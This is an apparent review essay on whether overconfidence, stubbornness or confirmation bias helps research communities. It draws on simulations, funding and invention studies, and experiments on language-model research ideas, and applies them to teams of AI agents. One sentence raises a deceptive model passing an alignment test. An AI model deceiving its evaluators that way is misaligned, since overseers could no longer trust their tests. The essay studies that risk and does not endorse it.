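Suppose three doctors start with probabilities of 52%, 55% and 60% that B is better. All three prescribe B, and by bad luck it works for only 480 of each doctor's 1,000 patients. If they share their results, each of them sees 1,440 successes in 3,000 treatments, and their probabilities fall to 40%, 43% and 48%. All three switch to A. They already know A's success rate, so they learn nothing about B from prescribing A, and they never return to the better drug. If they had kept their results to themselves, their probabilities would have fallen only to 48%,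 51% and 56%, and two of them would have gone on testing B. Disappointing results are common when the drugs are so similar. About 46% of batches of 1,000 patients on B contain fewer than 500 successes.

Each doctor updates correctly, but the group fails in the same way as the short-sighted agents studied by Banihashem and colleagues. More generally, a group can be irrational even when its members are rational, and vice versa. Philosophers call this the independence thesis.

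Zollman compared networks of three to ten scientists. Groups in which each scientist shared results with only two neighbours took longer to agree than groups in which everyone shared with everyone else, but they were right more often. A misleading batch of results reached only a few scientists at a time, so the others kept testing the better option, and their results eventually spread.

In 2010, Zollman published a version in which scientists hold their beliefs with different strengths. Each belief has an α and a β, as in Thompson sampling, which work like counts of past successes and failures. In Gabriel and O'Connor's example, an agent with α and β both at 2 expects a 50% success rate, and three failures in a row lower this to 29%. With both at 500, the same failures lower it only to 49.9%. An agent that starts with both at 500 before running any trials is overconfident.

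Zollman found that extreme starting beliefs also protect a group from settling too early, because some members keep testing an option after the others have given up on it. But a group with both extreme beliefs and limited communication did worse than a group with only one. Zollman explains that the two together "make the diversity too stable" (quoted in *transient diversity*, an entry in Concept Cartography's online glossary). The scientists learn so slowly that they fail to agree even when the evidence is good. A developer who made AI agents overconfident to keep their ideas varied would therefore need to know how varied those ideas already were.

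### Ignoring unwelcome results

Gabriel and O'Connor studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Their agents always accept their own results, but they accept a colleague's results only with the probability

λᵗ,

where λ (lambda) is the probability that the agent would have given those results beforehand, and t sets the strength of the bias. With t at 0, an agent accepts everything. With t at 0.5, it accepts a result that it considered 5% likely about 22% of the time.

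Groups with this bias agreed on the better option more often than groups without it, and within the range tested, more bias made groups more accurate. This held for several kinds of network, and in a second version where agents looked only at which option a batch of results favoured. The bias always slowed agreement, sometimes dramatically, and it made little difference when the problem was easy.

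The rule makes agents ignore results that fit their beliefs as well as results that don't, since any exact number of successes in 1,000 trials is unlikely. An agent that is certain of a 50% success rate gives exactly 500 successes a probability of 2.5%, although no other result is more likely. When t is 0.25, one of the values used in the simulations, the agent would still ignore that result 60% of the time. Part of the benefit may therefore come from reduced communication in general, as in Zollman's networks. Gabriel and O'Connor compare the two effects.

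A stronger bias did harm. When agents discarded every result whose probability fell below a fixed threshold, groups often split permanently into camps that could no longer persuade each other. A very low threshold sometimes helped slightly, but higher ones left fewer agents with true beliefs. Even moderate bias can keep a group divided for a long time, so a project with a deadline might end before the benefit appears.

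These agents also make worse choices while they ignore their colleagues' results. The statistician I. J. Good proved that an individual who wants to choose well never expects to lose by taking account of free evidence. The group gains only because the biased agents' choices keep both options under test. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many aids to group problem solving, including individual inertia, noisy communication and sparse networks, work in this way, by keeping a variety of solutions in play until the group agrees. If variety produces the benefit, a group may be able to get that variety without biased members.

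### A narrow effect with cheaper alternatives

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations under a much wider range of conditions and found that limiting communication seldom helped. With ten agents each running 1,000 trials per round, limiting communication raised the success rate by less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time and the other worked 50%. When the better option worked at least 52.5% of the time, limiting communication made no difference. Telling 52.5% apart from 50% takes only about 1/625 as many trials as telling 50.1% apart from 50%, so nearly every group finds the better option.

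Larger groups also gained little accuracy from sharing less, and they took much longer. With 100 agents and the original difference of 0.1 percentage points, groups that shared everything were right in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds. Groups in which each agent had two neighbours were right every time, but took 1,977 rounds.

Limited communication helps most when the options are nearly equal, the group is small and data are scarce. A team of five AI agents that judges each method by a few noisy training runs could meet these conditions. However, picking the worse of two nearly equal methods usually does little harm. In Zollman's original set-up, a group that settles on the worse option loses one success per thousand trials. Limiting communication would matter more to such a team if very small samples made even a much larger difference between methods hard to see. Rosenstock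 and colleagues found that smaller batches strengthen the benefit of limited communication.

They consider it odd to share less data when good data are hard to get. A community could instead require more evidence before it drops a theory, or include people who keep investigating both options. They also re-examined a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which agents usually choose what looks best but sometimes try the other option. Sparse networks did better when agents explored 5% of the time, but full communication did better when they explored 35% of the time. A group that explores on purpose therefore has less reason to hide results from its members, although this effect also faded as the options became easier to tell apart.

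Gabriel and O'Connor acknowledge that stubbornness may not be the best way to get variety. They cite Carlos Santana, who argues that stubborn scientists can damage public trust in science, and that a community can get at least some of the same variety with fewer downsides. Scientists know most about work that resembles their own, for instance, so different groups keep following different leads even if everyone is open-minded. Jingyi Wu and O'Connor propose that funding bodies spread their money over several topics. Individual scientists could then take account of all the evidence, and somebody would still be testing the less popular theories.

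Funders have limited control over which methods scientists pursue, because scientists choose their own topics and labs cannot easily change equipment. A developer running a team of AI agents has far more control. It can assign three agents to the leading method and one to each of two less favored methods, then change the assignment the next day. It can get the less favored methods tested without making any agent believe in them.

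### Changing beliefs and changing what gets tested

Justin and colleagues separated the two most clearly. They were replying to a 2010 simulation by Igor Douven, in which agents who averaged their opinions with others' came closer to the truth but took longer. All of Douven's agents received evidence in the same way, so the simulation could not show how opinions affect what people choose to investigate.

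In the new model, groups of 3 to 12 agents chose between two options, which succeeded 50.1% and 50% of the time. Each agent ran 1,000 tests per round for 10,000 rounds and shared all its data with everyone. When agents disagreed, some ignored the others' opinions, some moved to the group's average, and some kept their own estimate but held it less firmly. Justin and colleagues combined each of these responses with three rules for choosing what to test, and ran every combination 1,000 times for each group size.

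When agents always tested the option they thought best, those who ignored others' opinions did significantly better. Agents who averaged their opinions agreed at the end of every round, so they all tested the same option, and unlucky early results could turn the whole group away from the better one. Holding estimates less firmly had a similar effect, because all the agents then followed the latest data.

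This disadvantage disappeared under the second rule, which had each agent test the option it thought worse with a probability of 0.5% per round. Agents who averaged their opinions then did as well as those who ignored each other's opinions. Over 10,000 rounds, each agent would spend about 50 rounds on the option it thought worse. A group of ten would run about 500,000 such tests, enough to correct many early mistakes. A project with time for only 20 rounds would need to explore much more often.

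Under the third rule, agents were stubborn only in choosing what to test. An agent kept testing its current option until the other had looked better for ten rounds, but it still updated its beliefs on the evidence. Every group did better with this rule than when agents switched immediately. Agents who ignored others' opinions still had an advantage, but it shrank as the delay grew. With ten agents and a delay of 50 rounds, those who ignored others' opinions found the better option in 95.7% of runs, compared with 93.1% for those who averaged. So moving towards others' opinions can do some harm even when agents don't always test the option they think best, though much less than when they do.

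For AI agents, the delay rule is a useful model of persistence without overconfidence. An agent that follows it can report that it now prefers the other method and still finish its planned experiments on the current one. The simulated agents that ignored opinions still used all the shared data, so their success gives no reason to make an AI agent disregard results. The opinions they ignored differed from their own only because each agent had started with different random beliefs.

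### Copies of one model and the limits of the simulations

In these simulations, stubbornness helps because agents start with different beliefs and hold on to them. Copies of one AI model start with similar beliefs, so making them all overconfident could make every copy stick to the same idea. Mixing models from different companies may not add much variety either, since the three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues often made the same predictions. A developer would do better to assign the copies different ideas, or to give each copy a small chance of testing an idea it does not favour.

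None of the simulations can show whether conviction makes a researcher work harder, because an agent runs 1,000 tests of its chosen option in every round, whether it gives that option a 51% or a 99% chance of being better. The simulations also give agents a fixed list of options, so they cannot show whether overconfident people invent more ideas or better ones. Finally, the agents all accept the same measure of success, but an alignment researcher may have to use a test that a deceptive model can pass. A stubborn researcher could then collect a lot of misleading support for a bad method.

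Rosenstock and colleagues treat models like Zollman's as accounts of what might happen in a real community, and think an effect should hold under different assumptions before anyone relies on it. By that standard, the need for a period of varied testing has good support, but the benefits specific to stubbornness have much less. Gabriel and O'Connor note that experiments on this are difficult to run with people, because researchers can't easily give one group confirmation bias and remove it from another. Developers might be able to run a similar experiment with AI agents by training or instructing otherwise identical teams to treat unwelcome results differently.

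## Studies of research portfolios, inventors and managers

Papers and patents show how much risk scientists, inventors and companies took and how well those risks turned out. They rarely show what anyone expected beforehand, so most of this evidence is about boldness, though a few studies of inventors and chief executives also measure overconfidence.

### Safe and risky papers

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured risk-taking in biomedical chemistry. They used almost 6.5 million Medline abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that had appeared in the same article. An article could repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical new to the network. From 1983 to 2008, repeats made up 85.8% of the links in published work, new links between known chemicals 12.4%, and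 links to new chemicals 1.8%. A university announcement of the paper's final version, *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), counts papers instead of links and reports that more than 60% made no new connection.

These shares barely changed over 25 years, while untested links grew from 22 times the number of known ones in 1983 to 188 times in 2008. Most untested links are probably worthless, but Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were passing up chances to explore.

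Risky papers earned more on average. Over their first three years, papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. Citations to the rarer kinds of work also varied more. To find out whether the extra citations make up for the extra failures, Foster and colleagues worked out when a scientist who cares only about citations would have no preference between a safe project and a new link:

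p(new) × 11.00 = p(repeat) × 8.38,

where p is the chance that a project leads to a published paper. The new link breaks even if its chance is 76% of the safe project's, and a new chemical breaks even at 65%. If 90% of safe projects led to a paper, for example, the risky ones would need success rates of about 69% and 58%. Foster and colleagues think the true rates are lower, so that playing safe is usually better for a career.

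However, they could not observe those rates, because Medline has no record of projects that never led to a paper. The citation averages cover only the projects that did, and the conclusion about careers depends on a guess about the rest.

The three-year limit may also make risky work look worse than it is. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed about a million articles from 2001, in all disciplines, for 14 years. They counted an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and as more novel the less those journals had in common. Only 11% of articles cited any new pair. Compared with articles that cited none, the most novel 1% in each field had a 15% wider spread of citations and 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year.

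Highly novel articles gained that advantage only from the fourth year. In the first three years, they were less likely than others to be among the most cited. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to pull ahead. The recognition also came mainly from other fields, and highly novel articles appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower. Training an AI evaluator to predict early citations would therefore teach it to mark down some of the best ideas.

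But a 40% increase in the odds is modest in absolute terms. If a comparable ordinary article has a 1% chance of being a big hit, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance.

Foster and colleagues suspect that scientists who take such risks are hoping for fame. They found that papers by the winners of 137 prizes, published up to 30 years before the award, contained more new chemicals and more new links within established clusters of research than the average paper. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) found that winners were already more innovative than matched scientists without a prize before the award, and that the gap did not grow afterwards, so it is unlikely that the money and security of a prize made them bolder.

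Neither comparison shows how many scientists took similar risks and won nothing. Foster and colleagues leave open whether prize winners start a larger number of risky projects, have better foresight or are luckier. These records also don't show whether a scientist was overconfident, because someone who expects one risky project in twenty to succeed can publish the same papers as someone who expects all twenty to succeed.

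### What would suit science as a whole

A choice that is sensible for one scientist's career can still slow everyone down. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues tried to measure this in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), using a similar network of molecules. They defined efficiency as the number of experiments a community needs to uncover a given share of the network's links. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), they tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and compared the best with what scientists had done.

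In a young field, the typical strategy of studying well-known molecules and their neighbours works well, because many nearby experiments reveal something new. Once those experiments run out, the most efficient strategies involve riskier experiments on more distant pairs of molecules, but real scientists became more conservative as their fields matured. Publishing failures would also have sped up discovery, because others could have avoided repeating them.

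The search targeted a network of links that scientists had already found by 2010, so links that everyone missed do not count. Ball adds in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that working out how a known drug acts can be very useful without creating a new link. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), Daniele Fanelli, a Stanford University researcher who studies research practices, points out that the data cannot show why scientists choose safe experiments. They may have good scientific reasons. The Stanford statistician John Ioannidis says that step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation.

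Some neglected topics do look like missed opportunities. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018) found that biologists overlook even highly promising human genes that they could study with existing technology. Career pressure may be one cause. Another may be that risky successes are hard to pass on to students. In O'Connor's simulations in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), that difficulty was enough to make cautious labs take over. A developer who keeps copying the AI agent with the best recent results might get the same drift towards caution. In another simulation, Louis and Dubova found in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) that copying apparently successful theories narrowed the search and widened the gap between how good theories seemed and how good they were.

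### Funding that tolerates failure

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into that project, knowing that failure would end his funding, and it led to a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize in medicine.

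Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) open *Incentives and Creativity* with this story but warn that it may be untypical, because scientists who made similar bets and lost their grants seldom get to tell their stories. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared two whole groups of scientists who worked under different rules.

The first group had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that chooses people and lets them change direction freely. It appoints them for about five years, typically renews the appointment at least once, and keeps funding them for two years if it decides not to renew. The first review is lenient. About 16% of investigators lost their appointment at that review, and their recent achievements did not significantly affect the decision. At the second review 28% lost it, and achievements affected the decision. A typical NIH grant lasts three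 to five years, pays for a specified project, and is hard to renew after a failure.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, who still depended largely on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointments, and measured how each group's output changed afterwards. HHMI support was associated with increases of 39% in papers, 55% in papers among the 5% most cited, and about 96% in papers among the top 1%.

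HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This estimate is weaker than the others because it doesn't compare changes over time. A second measure of failure, the number of papers in the bottom quarter for citations, was also higher, but that estimate was imprecise. Still, if HHMI had merely picked better scientists, one would expect more successes and fewer failures. An increase in both suggests that the scientists were taking bigger risks. Their topics also changed more than the comparison group's, with about 10% less overlap between their earlier and later keywords.

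The two groups performed about equally well for the first three years after the appointments, and the HHMI group began to pull ahead only after four or five years. A funder that judged the programme after three years would have seen no clear benefit.

HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, so Azoulay and colleagues cannot rule out that its judges are good at spotting people who are about to try something new. The investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists with NIH funding. The blog Nintil calls the effect "huge, perhaps too good to be true" and, like Azoulay and colleagues, doubts that a programme for a narrow elite would work on a large scale.

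If the estimates are even roughly right, a funder can get more exploration by penalizing failure less. HHMI did not ask researchers to be more confident in their ideas. Its prestige may have made them more confident anyway, but the study did not measure that.

One of the study's minor findings is that when HHMI investigators applied for NIH grants, reviewers gave their proposals worse scores than those of the comparison group. The investigators may have put less work into applications they hardly needed. The reviewers may also have disliked the kind of proposal that was producing the hits, as NIH reviewers had disliked Capecchi's.

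### Inventors who carry on after bad news

Thomas Åstebro, an economist at HEC Paris, and several co-authors have studied independent inventors, who risk their own time and savings. Many of them ask experts whether an invention is worth developing. In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007), Åstebro and two colleagues studied inventors whom the experts told to stop. The advice predicted failure well, but 29% of the inventors kept spending money and 51% kept spending time.

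Surveys showed that inventors were more overconfident and more optimistic than the general population. In this study, overconfidence means overrating one's own judgement, and optimism means expecting things to turn out well. Only optimism affected who carried on after the advice to stop, with optimists spending 166% more than pessimists. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza's thesis about inventors who consulted a Canadian agency, also found that optimism had an effect and overconfidence did not. The thesis found an effect of the illusion of control too, which is the belief that one can influence chance outcomes.

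An optimist who gives a hopeless invention a good chance of success is overstating a probability, so the distinction between the two traits matters less here than it may seem. The result partly supports the idea that people need conviction to persist. However, these inventors persisted with projects that experts had good reason to reject, partly because they had already spent money on them. The result doesn't suggest that optimists were better at choosing which negative verdicts to ignore.

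Åstebro's earlier paper, *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), examines the financial returns on 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Of those 75, six earned returns above 1,400%, but 60% lost money. An inventor's chance of a return that high was about 1 in 180. Someone who had financed all 1,091 would still have earned an average of 11.4% a year before tax, which is more than a safe investment pays but less than the long-run returns on risky securities or early-stage venture capital.

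An investor with a share in every invention could have made that return while expecting each one to fail. Some classes of invention did significantly better than others and were identifiable in advance, so an investor could have earned more by favoring them. But the investor would have needed inventors to come up with the ideas, and optimism may be part of the reason they did. The records cannot show how many of the six great successes calibrated inventors would have produced.

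Some inventors may know the odds and like long shots. Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Skewness Seeking*, gave students and experienced executives a series of lotteries in a laboratory. Both groups chose more risk when a lottery offered a small chance of a large prize. This preference can therefore produce the same behaviour as a mistaken forecast, and a record of who kept inventing does not show which of the two was responsible.

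### Overconfident chief executives

The best-known evidence in favour of overconfidence comes from large companies. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, studied US firms between 1993 and 2003. They inferred chief executives' confidence from behaviour because they could not ask them for forecasts. Executives often receive options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Since much of their wealth already depends on the company, most would be wise to cash in the options once the share price has risen far enough. The researchers treated executives who kept their options longer as overconfident. As a second measure, they counted how often the press described an executive as confident or cautious.

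Companies with overconfident executives spent more on research and obtained more patents, and other patents cited theirs more often. They also produced more innovation from the same research budget. But their share prices were more volatile, and the gain in innovation appeared only in innovative industries.

The measure may capture something other than overconfidence. An executive may hold on to options because they like risk, or because they have good information that a new product will do well. Cause and effect may also run the other way. Innovative companies may hire confident people, and a string of successful patents would make almost anyone more confident and earn them flattering press coverage.

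Even if overconfidence did cause the extra patents, the study does not compare overconfident executives with those who take risks while judging the odds realistically. An executive who thought a project had a 20% chance of success and funded it for the possible gain would count as overconfident only if this also showed up in their stock options or newspaper coverage. The finding could mean that overconfidence helps, or that most other executives are too cautious and anything that makes them less cautious helps.

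### Timid choices and bold forecasts

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue that managers make two opposite mistakes because they treat each decision as unique. Managers are too cautious because they consider a risky project on its own instead of as one of many the company will undertake. They are also too optimistic because they base their forecast on their plan for the project and neglect how similar projects turned out.

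Kahneman's own example of the second mistake was a team writing a school textbook and curriculum. Its members expected to need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, about comparable teams. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had known this but had not used it in the forecast. The team finished eight years later.

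Overconfidence can partly offset excessive caution. Suppose a project costs $1 million and returns $4 million if it succeeds, so it breaks even with a 25% chance of success. A manager who fears blame for a failure insists on at least a 60% chance, and so rejects a project with a 40% chance, even though it would earn $600,000 on average. An equally timid manager who adds 25 percentage points to every forecast estimates the chance at 65% and approves the project.

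As with the agents that looked only one trial ahead, an inflated estimate helps only if it is inflated by the right amount for the case. A manager who adds 50 percentage points approves projects with a true 10% chance of success, which lose $600,000 each on average. Correcting only one mistake can also make things worse. If a company trains this timid manager to forecast accurately but leaves the timidity in place, it will lose good projects.

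A developer who trains an AI research assistant to be calibrated could run into the same problem if the assistant is also timid. Training that penalises every failed experiment could make it timid. If the assistant is not timid, inflated forecasts have no timidity to offset and can only mislead. The developer would need to measure caution and confidence separately, for instance by recording the chance of success the assistant gives each idea and whether it decides to test it.

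### Pooling the risk

Kahneman and Lovallo's analysis also suggests a way to deal with the caution directly. Suppose the company with the $1 million projects runs 20 of them, each with an independent 40% chance of success. It expects a total profit of $12 million and loses money only if fewer than five succeed, which has about a 5% chance of happening. A manager judged on a single project has a 60% chance of a loss. The company can therefore get the projects approved without inflating the forecasts, by judging the manager on all 20 together.

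Scientists seldom have 20 projects to spread the risk over. James Evans, who worked on both network studies, told Inside Science that project-by-project funding makes it almost impossible for them to allocate risk "like a venture capitalist". Evans suggests funding people instead of projects, or rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs did at its height. Scientists there could work for years before anyone evaluated a project. The Gates Foundation has tried short applications, trial funding and review panels in some programmes, where an unusual idea needs a champion more than general approval. A developer with several AI evaluators could likewise test some of the ideas that one evaluator rates very highly, even when the average score is low.

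An AI developer is well placed to pool risk, because it pays for every agent's failures and benefits from every success. It loses this advantage if it rewards each agent only for its own experiments, because each agent then has the same incentives as a scientist on a three-year grant. The developer could avoid this by rewarding each agent for how much its idea improved the team's best result, although each agent's share of the credit could be hard to work out.

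The studies of HHMI and of inventors support pooling, but neither shows whether it can completely replace overconfidence. Pooling can fund a long shot, but somebody still has to think of it and work on it seriously, and human optimists may do this better than human realists. No study here compares equally able, equally well-funded researchers who differ only in their confidence.

Pooling also makes accurate forecasts more important. If each of the company's 20 projects has a 10% chance of success but its managers estimate 40%, the company's expected loss is $12 million, and the probability of a loss is about 96%. A single overrated project might still succeed by luck, but a funder that backs hundreds of long shots on inflated estimates is almost certain to lose money.

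## Experiments on research ideas written by language models

Human inventors may need optimism to come up with long shots, but a language model will write thousands of research ideas on request. It may therefore be limited by ideas that are too similar to one another, or that look promising and then fail, rather than by a lack of confidence.

Confident wording, novelty and variety are easy to confuse. A proposal is confidently worded if it promises success, and novel if it differs from earlier work. A set of proposals is varied if the proposals differ from one another. An agent could write 100 proposals that each promise a breakthrough and differ from earlier work, but are all versions of one idea.

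### Ideas that looked novel on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large comparison of research ideas from people and language models. Forty-nine language technology researchers each wrote one idea for a new way of prompting language models, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, so that neither side would gain from more polished or confident wording. Expert reviewers who did not know the source gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas 4.84. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance. On average, the researchers ranked their submissions at about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the model had not beaten their best work.

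The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic and ranked them to find the best. To find repeats, Si and colleagues turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and discarded any idea whose similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8. The ideas were novel but had little variety. Only about 200 of the 4,000 remained, although the agent had been shown the titles of its earlier ideas and told not to repeat them.

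Picking out the good ideas was also hard. When the researchers split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best model judge agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

High scores for a proposal don't show that the idea works. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each participant named preferred topics and was randomly assigned a human idea (19 people) or a model idea (24 people) on one of them. Participants had three months, could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 experts who did not know where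 the ideas came from wrote 181 reviews of these papers.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model ideas fell by 1.98 points overall, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, and they fell significantly more on all four measures. On effectiveness, which measures whether a method beats existing ones, the model ideas fell by 1.88 points and the human ideas by 0.05. The model ideas also fell by about a point on novelty, even though the proposed methods had not changed, which suggests that the first reviewers had been too generous.

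Because ideas were assigned at random, participants could not pick the most promising ones, and stronger researchers could not choose the human ones. A difference too large to be chance can then be attributed to the source of the ideas. However, 23 of the 66 people who signed up did not finish. Only one left because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. If some of them actually left because of their ideas, the two groups would no longer be fully comparable.

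Luck may also have exaggerated the gap. Before anyone tried them, the model ideas in this sample had scored 6.00 for effectiveness, compared with an average of only about 5.5 for model ideas in the 2024 study. The human ideas had scored 4.83, a little below their 2024 average of 5.10. Unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so some of the model ideas' fall would probably have happened anyway. Measured from the 2024 averages, model ideas fell by about 1.4 points and human ideas by about 0.3, so by this rough calculation model ideas still lost about a point more.

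The human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant when each project counts once. If every review counts separately, the human ideas are significantly better on everything except novelty. Counting projects is safer, because four or five reviews of the same paper provide little evidence about human ideas in general. The study shows that the model ideas lost their lead, but not whether they ended up worse.

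Before the experiments, reviewers often had to assume that a method would work, but afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and poorly chosen measures. Changes to the plans explain only a little of the fall in scores. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations with automatic scoring in six of the model-written ideas and none of the human-written ones, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

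The reviewers' forecasts for human ideas were well calibrated on average but barely discriminated between better and worse ideas. The reviewers expected an average effectiveness of 4.83, and later reviewers gave 4.78. But the correlation between an idea's effectiveness scores before and after was only 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for model ideas. With so few projects, the true correlations could be considerably higher, but a developer who chose experiments by these scores might have done little better than choosing at random.

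All of these ideas were about prompting, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind the models of late 2026, so the gap may now be larger or smaller.

### The kinds of ideas models propose

In July 2026, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the range of human and model ideas. They took 11,683 published papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and worked out which four to eight earlier papers had probably inspired each one. Nine models received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and had to propose a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted every human and model idea in two ways, with seven categories each:

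- **Opportunity**, the gap that makes the research worth doing. Categories include contradictory findings, missing explanations, risks of failure and separate literatures that need connecting.
- **Method**, the way the research fills the gap. Categories include formal derivation, building a tool, optimization and synthesis, which means combining existing approaches.

The aim was to connect separate literatures in only 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47% to 64% of the ideas from each model. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas. In a closer analysis of two of the models, "integrate" described the central step in 34% of their ideas and 2% of the human ones. Human researchers were about ten times as likely to replace one specific part of an existing method.

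Longer reasoning made the pattern stronger. The share of ideas that connected literatures rose from 50% to 71% when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts did not bring them closer to the human pattern either.

A set of proposals can be narrow even when each one is good. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, but Sonnet's proposals too were concentrated on connecting and combining.

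The set-up may exaggerate the difference. Models were prompted to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages combining them, although Chen, Zhao and Cohan saw the same preference with other prompts. The human ideas also came from finished papers, which authors revise in light of their results, while the models produced first drafts. An unusual mix of ideas is also not necessarily worse.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature of four fields of AI and computing up to the end of 2025, then scored more than 90,000 of their proposals on how much they anticipated the content of papers that people published in 2026. On average, the proposals scored 18% of what the human papers scored when compared with one another. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap. Models often chose the same problems as people, but rarely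 the same approach or research plan.

When experts reviewed proposals without knowing their source, they gave the lowest scores to those that matched no human paper. Model proposals in general trailed the human papers least on presentation and most on expected success. The gap in expected success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts were predicting success from a text, and in the 2025 study such predictions were barely related to results. Some proposals that match no human paper might also be overlooked opportunities, since experts may undervalue unusual ideas, as the NIH reviewers did with Capecchi's. Several of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models might do better.

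### Asking several models

A developer could try to get more varied ideas by using models from different companies. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models from four companies. Each model read papers in materials science and biology and proposed hypotheses that would extend them. Ten hypotheses from a single model were as varied as 2.9 completely different ones in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised these figures to only 3.6 and 3.1. Mixing models is still worthwhile if it costs nothing extra, but ten models provide much less variety than ten independent sources would.

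These figures depend on embeddings, which can make ideas look more alike than they are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models' answers to the same open-ended request had average similarities of 71% to 82%. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from that study and found that two answers expressing different ideas typically have a similarity of 70% to 72%, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Some real sameness remained, since pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 80% two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

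Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study had no human answers for comparison. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett made such a comparison using standard creativity tests. They found that models' answers are substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers are structured. Models' answers do seem less varied, but a similarity score alone doesn't show by how much.

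### Prompts, sampling and reading lists

The easiest way to get more varied ideas from a model is to ask for something unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write metaphors about 12 topics. When the prompt simply asked for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers mentioned a river. The researchers then tried prompts that asked for originality, or told the model to work out what most models would write and do something else. Variety as measured by embeddings rose sharply. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for creative briefs, where some prompts made individual ideas more novel but the models' ideas as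 a whole remained similar to each other.

Another technique, verbalized sampling, is to ask a model for several answers with a probability for each, and then pick from the list at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it as a way to get around training that favours typical answers. The probabilities describe how likely the model is to give each answer, not how likely an idea is to work, so the method doesn't change the model's confidence in its ideas. In tests reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), which did not involve research proposals, it did about as well as asking a model to list every answer, or slightly worse.

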